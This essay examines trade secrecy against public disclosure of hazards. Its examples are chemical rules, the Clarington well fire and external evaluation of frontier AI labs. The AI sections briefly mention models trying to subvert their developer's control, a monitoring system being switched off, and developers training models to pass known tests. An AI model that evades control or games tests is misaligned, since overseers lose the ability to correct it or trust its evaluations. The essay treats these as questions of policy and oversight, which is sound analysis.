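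Under OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard, an employer must be able to justify a claim of secrecy, but OSHA examines the claim only if the employer refuses a request for the information and somebody complains. The 1985 version of the standard did not require companies to disclose the proportions of a mixture. Since 2012, companies have had to disclose them unless the exact percentage is a trade secret. Under amendments from 2024, a company that withholds the percentage must give a range instead.

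### What neighbours may know

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Two years later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA). The law makes firms tell state and local planners and the fire department which hazardous chemicals they keep. Many firms also have to report what they release each year.

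A firm may withhold only the specific identity of a chemical. It has to put the general class of chemical in its place, and send the real name and its reasons for secrecy to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *EPCRA Section 322* sets out what the firm must show:

- It has told nobody except officials, its employees and people bound to secrecy, and it takes reasonable care to keep it that way.
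- No other law makes the name public.
- Disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position.
- Competitors could not readily discover the name by reverse engineering.

A firm that merely fears lawsuits cannot claim secrecy, because it must show that disclosure would harm its competitive position. Congress also set a $25,000 penalty for a frivolous claim and allowed no secrecy in the emergency notice that a firm must give when it accidentally releases a listed chemical.

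Anyone may petition EPA to release a chemical's secret name, without having to prove that the chemical has harmed them. The form gives the chemical's general class in place of its name, so people know that a name is being withheld and can ask for it. In Scheppele's terms, the law turns a deep secret into a shallow one. If the name stays secret, officials must still identify the chemical's adverse health effects and tell anyone who asks. This improves on the workplace rule because someone other than the manufacturer describes the danger.

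Section 323 of the Act lets health professionals obtain secret chemical names. In an emergency, a doctor or nurse treating a patient gets the name at once and can sign a confidentiality agreement later. A doctor, toxicologist or epidemiologist who works for the local government can also request a name in writing to study exposure in the community, even if no one has fallen ill.

The people who plan for accidents get less information. EPA will give secret chemical names to a state's governor, who may share them only with state employees. It decided against giving them to local planning committees because the committees' members may come from the public and industry. A committee planning for the tank beside the river might therefore know the class of chemical it holds but not the chemical's name.

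### Safety studies without names

These rules deal mostly with chemicals whose dangers somebody has already described. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals, also covers the evidence about a chemical's dangers. A firm that submits a health and safety study to EPA normally can't keep it secret. EPA (2010) gives two exceptions, for information that would disclose how a firm makes or processes a chemical, and for the share of each chemical in a mixture. The definition of a study, quoted in Environmental Defense Fund (2018), includes any study of any effect on health or the environment, along with the underlying information.

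Many firms submitted studies to EPA but marked the chemical's name as confidential. EPA posted these studies on its website, but the Center for Progressive Reform observes that they were of little use to outside researchers. A researcher might read that a substance caused tumours in rats, but could do little about it without knowing which substance it was.

EPA announced in 2010 that it would deny most claims that chemical names in health and safety studies are confidential, but lawyers still argue about them. Duvall (2018), in *CBI in TSCA Health and Safety Studies*, makes the industry's case that Congress meant to publish the studies while protecting secret names. Congress amended TSCA in 2016 to say that the rule on disclosing these studies does not authorise EPA to disclose formulas, including molecular structures, that reveal how a firm makes a chemical. The Environmental Defense Fund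 maintains that hiding names in safety studies is illegal, and it seems to have the better reading of the law. The amendment protects a structure that reveals how the chemical is made. Many structures don't, so a firm should have to show that its own does.

Another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, objects to EPA publishing full reports because companies spend millions of dollars on them. This expense is a reason to make rivals pay for relying on the data, as McGarity and Shapiro proposed, but not a reason to stop neighbours from reading it.

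A rule requiring studies to be published also has no effect when no studies exist. TSCA did not require a firm to test a new chemical before notifying EPA, and EPA reported in 2007 that only about 15% of notices contained any information on health effects, as cited by Graves and Katyal. Firms may also have studies they have not submitted. EPA has delayed reporting under its December 2024 health and safety data rule until May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

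The 2016 amendments did make secrecy harder to keep. A firm must now justify most claims when it makes them, and most expire after ten years. This is close to the time limit Lyndon wanted, except that EPA can extend a claim for up to ten more years. EPA's first list of claims scheduled to expire, published in April 2026, contains 294 claims, some of which concern reports of substantial risk (Marrapese, 2026, *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*). The agency expects claims in several thousand submissions to reach their limit by the end of 2027 (Boucher, 2026, *EPA Prepares For TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns And Litigation*).

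### Emissions in European law

Disclosure under European law depends more on where a substance goes. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, gives people a right to environmental information that public authorities hold. Under the EU laws that implement it, an authority may usually refuse to release commercial secrets, but it can't refuse on that ground if the information relates to emissions into the environment. For documents held by EU institutions, a 2006 regulation deems the public interest in disclosing such information to override the commercial interest. This rules out weighing the two case by case, which Lyndon thought favoured firms.

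This rule is morally attractive because a firm that releases something into the air its neighbours breathe can hardly claim that the release is no concern of theirs. But the rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as information about an emission.

In *Bayer CropScience* (2016), a Dutch beekeepers' foundation had asked the national regulator for documents about imidacloprid, an insecticide that can harm bees, and Bayer objected. The EU's Court of Justice held that emissions include pesticide spraying and any other release that is foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use, not just what comes out of industrial plants. The public may learn what substance is released, how much, when and where. It may also see studies of how far the spray drifts and what residues it leaves, so that people can check whether the regulator assessed the emissions correctly.

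The Court set a limit on the same day in *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland*. Greenpeace and another campaign group wanted the withheld parts of an assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate, including details of its impurities and the composition of test batches. The General Court, a lower court, had ordered disclosure because the information was linked directly enough to emissions. The Court of Justice found this reading too broad, because almost everything about a pesticide has some link to its release and hardly any secret would have survived. It sent the case back, and in 2018 the General Court upheld the refusal to disclose, reasoning that glyphosate reaches the environment only as part of a finished product and that national authorities assess those emissions when they authorise the product.

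In the next glyphosate cases, the General Court ruled for disclosure instead. In *Tweedale v EFSA* and *Hautala v EFSA* (2019), a researcher and four members of the European Parliament sought unpublished studies of the chemical's toxicity and its potential to cause cancer. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) argued that laboratory studies of glyphosate's effects on animals are not about emissions. The court disagreed, because farmers had sprayed glyphosate for years and it left residues in water, plants and food. It held that the public was entitled to know how those emissions might affect people as well as how large they were.

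Together the cases draw roughly the right line between toxicity studies and manufacturing details. The rule would give the residents any figures on the vapour that an authority held. It would probably not help the town beside the tank, because the Court excluded purely hypothetical emissions and the tank is not supposed to leak. It also does not cover a file that the owners have never submitted. Since 2021, a separate EU law has required firms to notify EFSA of food and pesticide safety studies when they commission them, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide.

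American law has no emissions rule this strong. Graves and Katyal describe a 2017 case in which the Clean Water Act required that data on power plants' discharges be public, but a federal appeals court held that the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information prevailed.

Ohio's drilling law of 2012 gave firms more room than any of the other rules:

| Rule | What may stay secret | What must come out | Who else may see the secret | Who checks the claim |
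|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard Communication Standard | Names and exact proportions | Hazards and precautions | Health professionals, and workers who show a need | OSHA, after a complaint |
| EPCRA | Names | General class and health effects | EPA, governors and health professionals | EPA, on a petition or its own initiative |
| TSCA | Processes, proportions and some names | Health and safety studies | Governments, health professionals and emergency responders | EPA, for names of marketed chemicals and a sample of other claims |
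| EU emissions rule | Secrets unrelated to emissions | Emissions and their effects | The authority that holds the documents | That authority, then the courts |
| Ohio's drilling law | Names of ingredients | Other ingredients, after the job | The state's oil and gas chief, emergency responders and treating medical staff | Nobody, unless someone entitled to sue does so |

### The fire at Clarington

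In June 2014, the oil services company Halliburton was working at a gas well near Clarington, a village in eastern Ohio, that belonged to the Norwegian company Statoil. On the morning of the 28th, a hydraulic line broke and sprayed fluid onto hot equipment. The fire spread to about 20 trucks and set off more than 30 explosions, and people in 25 homes within a mile had to leave.

Justice (2014) says in *Statoil Eisenbarth Well Response*, the federal coordinator's report on the emergency, that the fire involved more than 25,000 gallons of various products, although the amounts listed in the report add up to about 54,000. Firefighters sprayed at least 300,000 gallons of water, and the runoff carried chemicals into a tributary of Opossum Creek, which joins the Ohio River 1.7 miles above a public water intake. Early the next morning, inspectors found dead fish about three and a half miles downstream.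 State wildlife officers estimated that 70,000 fish had died along five miles of water.

The products lost in the fire included about 7,040 gallons of GasPerm 1000. Officials knew some of its ingredients, including isopropanol and citrus extract, but Halliburton had listed the rest as proprietary.

Halliburton had named the main ingredient of another product on the site, which was a phosphonium compound. There was no approved standard test for it, but because officials knew the name, they could obtain an industry method on 29 June and pass it to Statoil's consultants so that a laboratory could start developing a test. For the secret part of GasPerm 1000, officials could only note that they would add whatever tests proved necessary.

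Halliburton gave the secret chemical names to the state's oil and gas chief and to firefighters within two days, according to Mother Jones' *Halliburton Fracking Spill Mystery* (2014). State law entitled them to the names in an emergency but barred them from sharing the information, even with environmental and public health officials. EPA and its Ohio counterpart got the names on 3 July, five days after the fire began. By then the chemicals had probably reached or passed towns that get their drinking water from the river. Halliburton said it would have told the agencies earlier if they had asked, but Ohio's agency said a representative had asked for a complete list just after the spill.

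Accounts differ even about the firefighters. Kowalski's *Ohio firefighters kept in the dark on drilling and fracking chemicals* reports that the county's emergency director and other firefighters waited days for the information. Mother Jones adds that local water authorities, the company monitoring the water and nearby residents never got a full list of the chemicals.

Investigators found that fluids from the site had used up the oxygen in the creek, so the fish deaths cannot be blamed on the secret ingredient. Insurance Journal (2015) reports fines of about $223,000 against Statoil. When EPA finally learned the chemicals' names, it concluded that its existing tests were adequate, with a small addition to the reporting. State officials said that the river had diluted the chemicals enough for the water to be safe. But for five days the agencies could not tell whether they were testing for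 the right chemicals.

The effects on people are less clear. *An Environmental FOIA* (Dean, 2021) describes the case of Rebecca Bowen, who lived near the well. Doctors told her that breathing the air had damaged her daughter's oesophagus, and they found spots on her husband's lung. Federal officials detected no volatile organic compounds in the air around the homes, but they arrived at about eight in the evening, when the fire had largely burned out. Nobody can now say what the family breathed that morning, and the secrecy made it harder to find out.

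The law had an exception for emergencies, so lawmakers had foreseen the problem, but they seem to have imagined a fire that only firefighters would have to deal with. Even for firefighters, a right to ask is not enough. Water puts out some chemical fires and spreads others, and Silverio Caggiano, a battalion chief in Youngstown, told Kowalski that he has to decide what to do within the first 30 minutes.

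Suing to learn the chemicals' names beforehand was not easy either. Insurance Journal (2012) reported, while the legislature was considering the 2012 bill, that it would let owners of well properties and their adjacent neighbours challenge a claim of secrecy. Environmentalists complained that everyone else would have to show current or potential harm from the secret chemicals. Someone living five miles downstream would thus have had to prove that a chemical might hurt her before she could learn what it was.

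After the fire, Governor John Kasich said that if the information was not reaching enough people, "we need to widen it" (WOSU Public Media, 2014). An early version of the 2015 budget would have let the state share secret chemical names with emergency responders. Legislators soon removed the provision, as they had a similar one in 2013.

### How often firms claim secrecy

Firms claim secrecy very often when doing so takes little effort. Graves and Katyal cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, that found confidentiality claims in 95% of notices of new chemicals. An older review summarised by the Environmental Defense Fund found claims in more than a quarter of the notices in which firms told EPA about a substantial risk. In four in five of those claims, the firm reported a danger but tried to keep the chemical's name secret.

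Fracturing companies behave similarly. According to Graves and Katyal, a 2014 federal report found that they claimed trade secrecy 84% of the time. Kowalski reports that companies in Ohio used at least one secret ingredient at more than 1,400 wells between 2013 and 2018. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New Ohio Law Limits Disclosure of Fracking Fluid Ingredients* (2012) pointed out that companies there did not have to substantiate such claims.

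Since 2016 EPA has had to review secrecy claims for the names of chemicals already on the market, along with at least a quarter of most other claims, within 90 days. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to 1 April 2025. (CBI stands for confidential business information.)

| Final decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 6,483 | 61% |
| Denied in full | 3,042 | 28% |
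| Approved in part | 1,168 | 11% |
| **Total** | **10,693** | **100%** |

In nearly two in five cases, the firm lost at least part of its claim. Some of these firms may have been careless with the paperwork rather than dishonest. An approval shows that the secret meets the Act's conditions for protection, but outsiders may still need the information, as when a doctor needs to know a chemical's name.

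Firms withdrew their claims in another 573 cases, and EPA found that 6,241 more were exempt or needed no decision. That leaves about 7,500 of the 25,027 cases without a result, a considerable backlog for a process with a 90-day deadline.

Reviewing confidentiality claims has also made chemical names public. EPA's *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory* lists 377 formerly secret identities that the agency published in 2021, 579 in 2023 and 1,109 in 2024. Not all of these had been overclaimed, since some chemicals lost their protection through a separate effort to identify which ones companies still used. But EPA probably would not have published 2,065 names if it had kept accepting claims without reviewing them.

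Firms will still go to court to protect secrets they care about. In a suit by the Environmental Defense Fund, a court ordered EPA to produce about 84 complete notices of new chemicals by 23 March 2026 and restricted who could see them. Boucher reports that the chemical company Arkema, whose notices were among them, sued that month to prevent the disclosure, and that EPA missed the deadline and asked for a delay.

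### Proposals for reform

Zink, in *When Trade Secrecy Goes Too Far*, would add the precautionary principle to the definition of a trade secret, so that information that endangers public health would lose its protection. The principle holds that uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it. Zink notes that 20 new chemicals reach the market in an average week, and argues that people who know nothing about them are serving as test subjects.

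Her proposal deals with uncertainty better than most existing rules, which work best for known dangers. But changing the definition seems too blunt. If the factory's recipe stopped being a trade secret because the process gives off a toxic vapour, the owners could lose their claim against the rival who bribed the technician for it, and the residents would gain nothing.

Graves and Katyal pay more attention to who wants the information. They argue that the public's interest tends to be stronger the further a claim is from market competition. They want courts to require claimants to identify the secret precisely and show that it has competitive value. They also suggest that legislatures let judges weigh the public interest, or exclude particular kinds of information, such as workplace injury statistics, from secrecy altogether.

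This approach works well when a firm has no real competitive interest. General Electric had contaminated the Hudson River with industrial chemicals and discussed the cleanup with EPA in private. When a public interest group asked for the records, EPA replied that they were confidential. The company had been arguing for a cheaper cleanup, and a court found nothing in the records that a business would protect for fear of competitors.

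It works less well for GasPerm 1000, because Halliburton's rivals might have wanted to know what was in it. Graves and Katyal themselves accept that chemical data mostly falls within traditional trade secret protection. A firm can have an honest commercial reason to keep a chemical's name secret even when people downstream urgently need to know it, so judges can't decide such cases by looking for a bad motive.

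Dean proposes a presumption, taken from British rules on environmental information, that such information is public when American agencies hold it. To keep it secret, a firm would have to show that its interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in disclosure. This puts the burden of proof on the side that knows what the files contain, and it would have spared the person five miles downstream from having to prove harm by an unknown chemical. But the presumption covers only information that agencies hold, and someone must still weigh the interests in each case.

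### Does a name give away the recipe?

Industry's best reply to all these proposals, made by fracturing companies, is that a competitor who knew a product's ingredients could work out its formula. This is sometimes true, depending on what else the competitor learns.

The simplest precaution is to publish the names without the proportions. Graves and Katyal cite a 1996 decision that the common names of a pesticide's inert ingredients, without the precise formulas, were not confidential under the Freedom of Information Act. ("Inert" ingredients are those that don't kill the pest, but they may still be toxic.)

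A firm can also disclose its ingredients while hiding which ones belong together. The Partnership for Policy Integrity, an advocacy group, suggests publishing every chemical used at a well in one randomly ordered list. Suppose a well uses 40 ingredients in a dozen products, and a rival wants to copy a product that contains three of them. The rival would face 9,880 possible combinations and would still have to work out the proportions.

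The arithmetic overstates the protection a little. A competent chemist will recognise 39 of the ingredients as standard and focus on the fortieth. If the firm's whole invention was to put that substance in the fluid, shuffling the list won't protect it.

Still, most ingredients are not inventions, so separate lists should have led firms to disclose many more of them. FracFocus, the website where many states have companies report their fluids, adopted such a system in 2016, partly to prevent reverse engineering. Dean cites a 2020 University of Chicago study that found companies were still withholding ingredients at high rates. Perhaps they feared that rivals would spot the unusual ones. Even without that fear, they had little incentive to stop, because they could keep claiming secrecy without giving reasons.

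Hazard information is easiest to separate from know-how when it concerns effects, because a rival learns almost nothing about the coating from what the factory's vapour does to people's lungs. A chemical's name can also be separated if the chemical is one of many ingredients, if rivals already know it, or if they could identify it by analysing the product. The name can't be separated if the secret is a new molecule. The firm can publish the molecule's effects and general class, but neighbours will have to trust the firm's account of the danger, which other scientists can't easily check. If the danger is serious, the firm should still disclose the name and be protected by limits on copying.

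Impurities can be just as difficult, as the Greenpeace case suggests, because they may both be poisonous and reveal how a firm makes its product. The herbicide 2,4,5-T, an ingredient of the defoliant Agent Orange, contained a highly toxic dioxin that forms in larger amounts if the reactor gets too hot. A manufacturer that published its dioxin levels would have told its neighbours what they were breathing and given competitors a hint about how it ran its reactor. But a competitor that used this information would have made a cleaner herbicide, which would have made its own neighbours safer too.

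## Is it enough to tell a regulator or an auditor?

In confidential disclosure, a firm reveals a secret to someone, such as a regulator or an auditor, who must not pass it on. The makers of 2,4,5-T, for example, could have shown their dioxin readings to a government chemist in confidence. She could have ordered them to run the reactor at a lower temperature, and their competitors would have learned nothing. Frontier AI developers now offer confidential disclosure as their main answer to people who want to know how dangerous their models are.

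### Why almost everyone likes it

Confidential disclosure appeals to people who disagree about why trade secrets deserve protection. Those who care about incentives worry that competitors will copy the coating, and a government inspector won't. Those who think of secrets as property can point to the Monsanto decision, where the Supreme Court said a secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. The owners keep that advantage if the regulator keeps the file confidential. Those who think it unfair to profit from someone else's work have no objection either, because the inspector doesn't sell coatings. Paine wanted people to be able to tell some people and not others, and the owners still can, although they can't choose whether the regulator is told. The technician also keeps most of her promise if she reports the vapour only to the regulator.

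The residents may gain too, because a toxicologist at the environmental agency will understand the test file better than most of them would and can order the owners to fit a filter. Telling an expert body about the engineered virus may be much safer than telling everyone.

Suppose the owners of the tank beside the river tell only a safety inspector, and she makes them fit the $8m valve that cuts the chance of failure to 0.4%. The firm then expects to make $38m, almost as much as with complete secrecy. The town expects to lose $36m, less than the $41m it would lose with a public warning and no valve, so society has an expected net gain of $2m.

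These figures assume that the inspector acts. If she does nothing, the expected loss to society is $50m, so she would have to act in more than 96% of such cases for the new production line to be worth building.

### Two regulators with a secret

*Publicizing Corporate Secrets for Public Good* (Morten, 2022) compares two American regulators that knew about a danger. In 1941, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the Winthrop Chemical Company had contaminated a best-selling antibiotic, with deadly results. Winthrop had put the tablet machines for two drugs side by side, where workers could easily mix the drugs up. The company promised to fix the problem quietly and resisted publicity, but the FDA issued a press release that included details of how Winthrop ran its factory.

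Winthrop reformed its process and replaced many of its executives. The FDA later wrote manufacturing rules for the whole industry, and it never faced legal liability for revealing the company's secrets. The layout of the machines was production know-how, but it also caused the danger, so the public benefited when competitors read about it.

The other regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Hundreds of people died when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. According to Morten, the FAA had concluded before the second crash that the plane's automatic flight control system had caused the first. But Boeing and the FAA withheld the system's documentation from pilots' unions, independent experts and Congress, saying it contained trade secrets. A congressional committee later found that their secrecy after the first crash had contributed to the second.

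Morten picked two cases that contrast well, and the committee blamed the FAA for many failures besides secrecy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy. But the 737 MAX is still a serious problem for the view that telling experts is enough, because the experts already had the information. Pilots could have used it in the cockpit, and passengers could have booked a different plane. Similarly, an inspector who orders a valve for the tank still can't get the town to practise an evacuation without telling residents why.

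The congressional committee attributed the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture, which happens when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to supervise. Confidentiality makes capture harder to detect. If the residents don't know about the vapour, they can't tell whether an inspector is negotiating hard over the filter or has accepted the owners' word that the vapour is harmless.

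Even an honest and energetic official may be unable to help. During the Clarington fire, the law barred Ohio's oil and gas chief from giving the names of the secret chemicals to the agencies testing the river.

The residents can sensibly leave the chemistry to an official only if they know roughly what she is supposed to be protecting them from. They need to know that the vapour exists, how bad it could be and what she has done about it, even if she keeps the rest of the file secret. People often leave dangers to officials in this way. Hardly any diners read the inspection report before eating in a restaurant, but they know that restaurant food can make them ill. If too many of them fall ill, they can complain, and vote for somebody who will hire better inspectors.

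### Letting more people in

Morten thinks regulators can share secret information without making it public. He proposes bounded "gardens" of such information, into which an agency admits only certain users for certain uses. Academic researchers might study a firm's data, for example, while competitors could not use it commercially. He argues that federal agencies often have the legal power to disclose even genuine trade secrets when this serves the public. The FAA disagrees, citing the criminal statute that Justice O'Connor relied on in the Monsanto case, but Morten thinks the FAA has misread the statute.

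The factory's neighbours could use such a garden by sending in their own toxicologist, who would check the owners' air readings and promise never to make a coating. This resembles McGarity and Shapiro's scheme for safety studies, which also restricts what people do with the information rather than who may learn from it.

Whether it is enough to tell a toxicologist depends largely on what she has to promise. If she may not tell the residents that the vapour is poisonous, they remain unaware of the danger. The conditions of her access should therefore stop her from passing on the process notes but leave her free to describe the danger. Firms will rightly object that each additional person who sees their secrets might leak them. That is a reason to withhold the most valuable know-how if outsiders can judge the danger without it.

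Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, also look for a middle way. They believe the public has good democratic and economic reasons to know more about AI, even if most people lack technical expertise. But they reject a popular proposal to exempt areas of significant public interest from trade secret protection, because they expect such exemptions to create uncertainty, cover too much and have too little effect.

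If a statute removed trade secret protection from AI information "of significant public interest", a developer could not know in advance whether a judge would think this covered its training methods. If the judge did, a departing engineer could sell those methods to a competitor, while the company would still not have to tell the public anything.

Keller and Aplin would rather have third parties take part in making AI transparent, and have stewards look after the public interest in it. They think this better suits a right to know that changes with the public's concerns. They have a point, because legislators can list only the dangers they have thought of, while a steward can ask about a new one as soon as they hear of it.

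Their objections are persuasive against broad carve-outs but less so against narrow ones. The EU's emissions rule applies to one kind of information, and although the courts took years to settle its boundaries, pesticide makers have not lost their manufacturing secrets under it. A legislature can also address the worry about effectiveness by requiring firms to publish the information as well as removing its protection. A steward will need some rule of this kind too, because otherwise the firm could refuse to show her a file or to let her talk about it.

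### Two kinds of disclosure in the EU's AI Act

It should be harder for a firm to withhold information from a regulator than from the public. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci argues that the EU's AI Act overlooks this difference. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, and allows them to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk. Gauci argues that firms can invoke secrecy with little evidence, while regulators must show that they need the material before they see it.

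He may overstate the conflict, since the article also requires that confidentiality not hinder effective enforcement, and officials would not need a duty to keep secrets if firms told them none. But he is right that the usual reasons for secrecy, such as the risk of copying by rivals, are mainly reasons against publication. They hardly justify a strict limit on what a regulator may read in private.

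Gauci would give firms 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. If they failed, the regulator would automatically get access to the material in a secure room. He also wants panels of cleared experts to help the regulator understand it. He points out that courts in competition cases already use confidentiality rings, in which only named people may read the sensitive documents. These reforms are sensible, but most would help regulators more than the public.

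### Evaluators inside AI companies

Frontier AI developers have set up confidential disclosure mostly by private agreement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, access much like an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

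Anthropic chose METR, whose team of six has company laptops and office space and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

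METR published its first large study under close access on 5 November. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic without payment, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that much of the speedup came from AI.

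Readers can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a much broader scope than the categories in its October announcement. The difference may be because the work began in August, before the announcement.

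The public still learned something from METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report said the true figure might plausibly exceed two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If an auditor had been able to read the private report but not write about it, the public would have been left with the more reassuring version.

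Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also called METR understaffed and pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR's willingness to publish an awkward comparison partly answers the worry about its independence, but doesn't address its lack of authority.

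Anthropic likens the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic can decline an evaluation. In September it chose not to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

### OpenAI's narrower version

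Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI selected them and agreed a separate scope with each.

The terms are clearest in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected safety evaluations and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

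OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models therefore leaves the public least informed about the models that evaluators most need to examine from inside the company. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. That is better than telling no one, but the committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

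Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their publication terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees, such as a claim that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a month, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, tell readers that OpenAI declined to provide confirmation or documents.

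Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Keeping the messages private may help engineers be candid, but assessors could read them without publishing them.

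Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic says it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses them?** | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| **What do they see?** | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor | Not specified in the pledge |
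| **What may they publish?** | Their own findings, with no company veto | Their own reports, though Transluce can't cover internal-only models | Not specified in the pledge |
| **Who may redact?** | Anthropic | OpenAI, by request | Not specified in the pledge |

In every column of the table, the company that creates the risk chooses who judges it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI believes its current programme already fulfils the accord. He finds this plausible, so the accord may require nothing beyond what the companies already do.

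### A committee asks for the missing pages

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, tested how much Anthropic will disclose in confidence when he asked for the unredacted METR report in November. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

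Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but said that this did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His reasoning is sound, because if the danger is that other developers will read the evidence, the company has no reason on that ground to withhold it from a committee of legislators. Anthropic could reasonably worry that politicians would leak the report, but it could let them read it in a locked room without taking copies.

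Even if Byrne gets his copy, the members will have a problem similar to the regulator's. They could use the evidence to decide how to vote on an AI bill, but they could not show it to the people who elected them. They could at least tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, and that assessment would come from people Anthropic did not choose.

### When the tests are secret too

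Governments can choose their own evaluators, but they can also be secretive. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the White House then said it would keep the framework secret. Officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that assesses AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

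There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer who knew a test's exact questions could train a model to pass it, and a list of what a model can do to a power grid could help an attacker. De Mooy accepts that the government may classify its benchmarks and specific technical findings. But she points out that the American government has for decades published the thresholds at which export controls apply, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

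Secrecy about the whole process goes much further, and makes the government's reassurance almost worthless. If an official told the residents downwind that the factory had passed a test, but would not say what the test was for or what would have counted as failing, they would learn only that an inspection had taken place. De Mooy wants the government to publish at least how many models it reviews each year, how long the reviews take and how they end. She also wants it to notify the public promptly, with reasons, whenever it restricts a model, and none of these disclosures would help a competitor train one.

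## What may frontier AI developers justifiably keep secret?

A government that wants to publish what it learns about AI models without helping anyone build one has to separate information about what a model can do from how its developer made it. Developers have to sort their own files the same way. Those files range from the model itself to records of what has gone wrong with it.

Frontier AI developers accept that much could go wrong with their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the main risks on behalf of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Somebody could use a model to make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, or a model could act on its own in ways its developer can't control.

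Nearly everyone such a disaster would hurt is an outsider. People can catch an engineered virus without ever having used a chatbot. Even a paying customer is in much the same position, because she paid for help with her emails and did not bargain over the chance that a stranger would use the same model to make a virus. Cancelling her subscription would not make her any safer. Developers could not pay for the damage a pandemic would cause, so the threat of lawsuits gives them too little reason to be careful.

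Developers might object that a stranger who misuses a model creates the risk, not the company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sensibly counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model would "materially contribute" to the harm, and it excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A developer is therefore responsible only for the danger its model adds, much as someone who leaves dynamite in an unlocked shed is partly responsible if a stranger uses it.

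### Rivals and attackers

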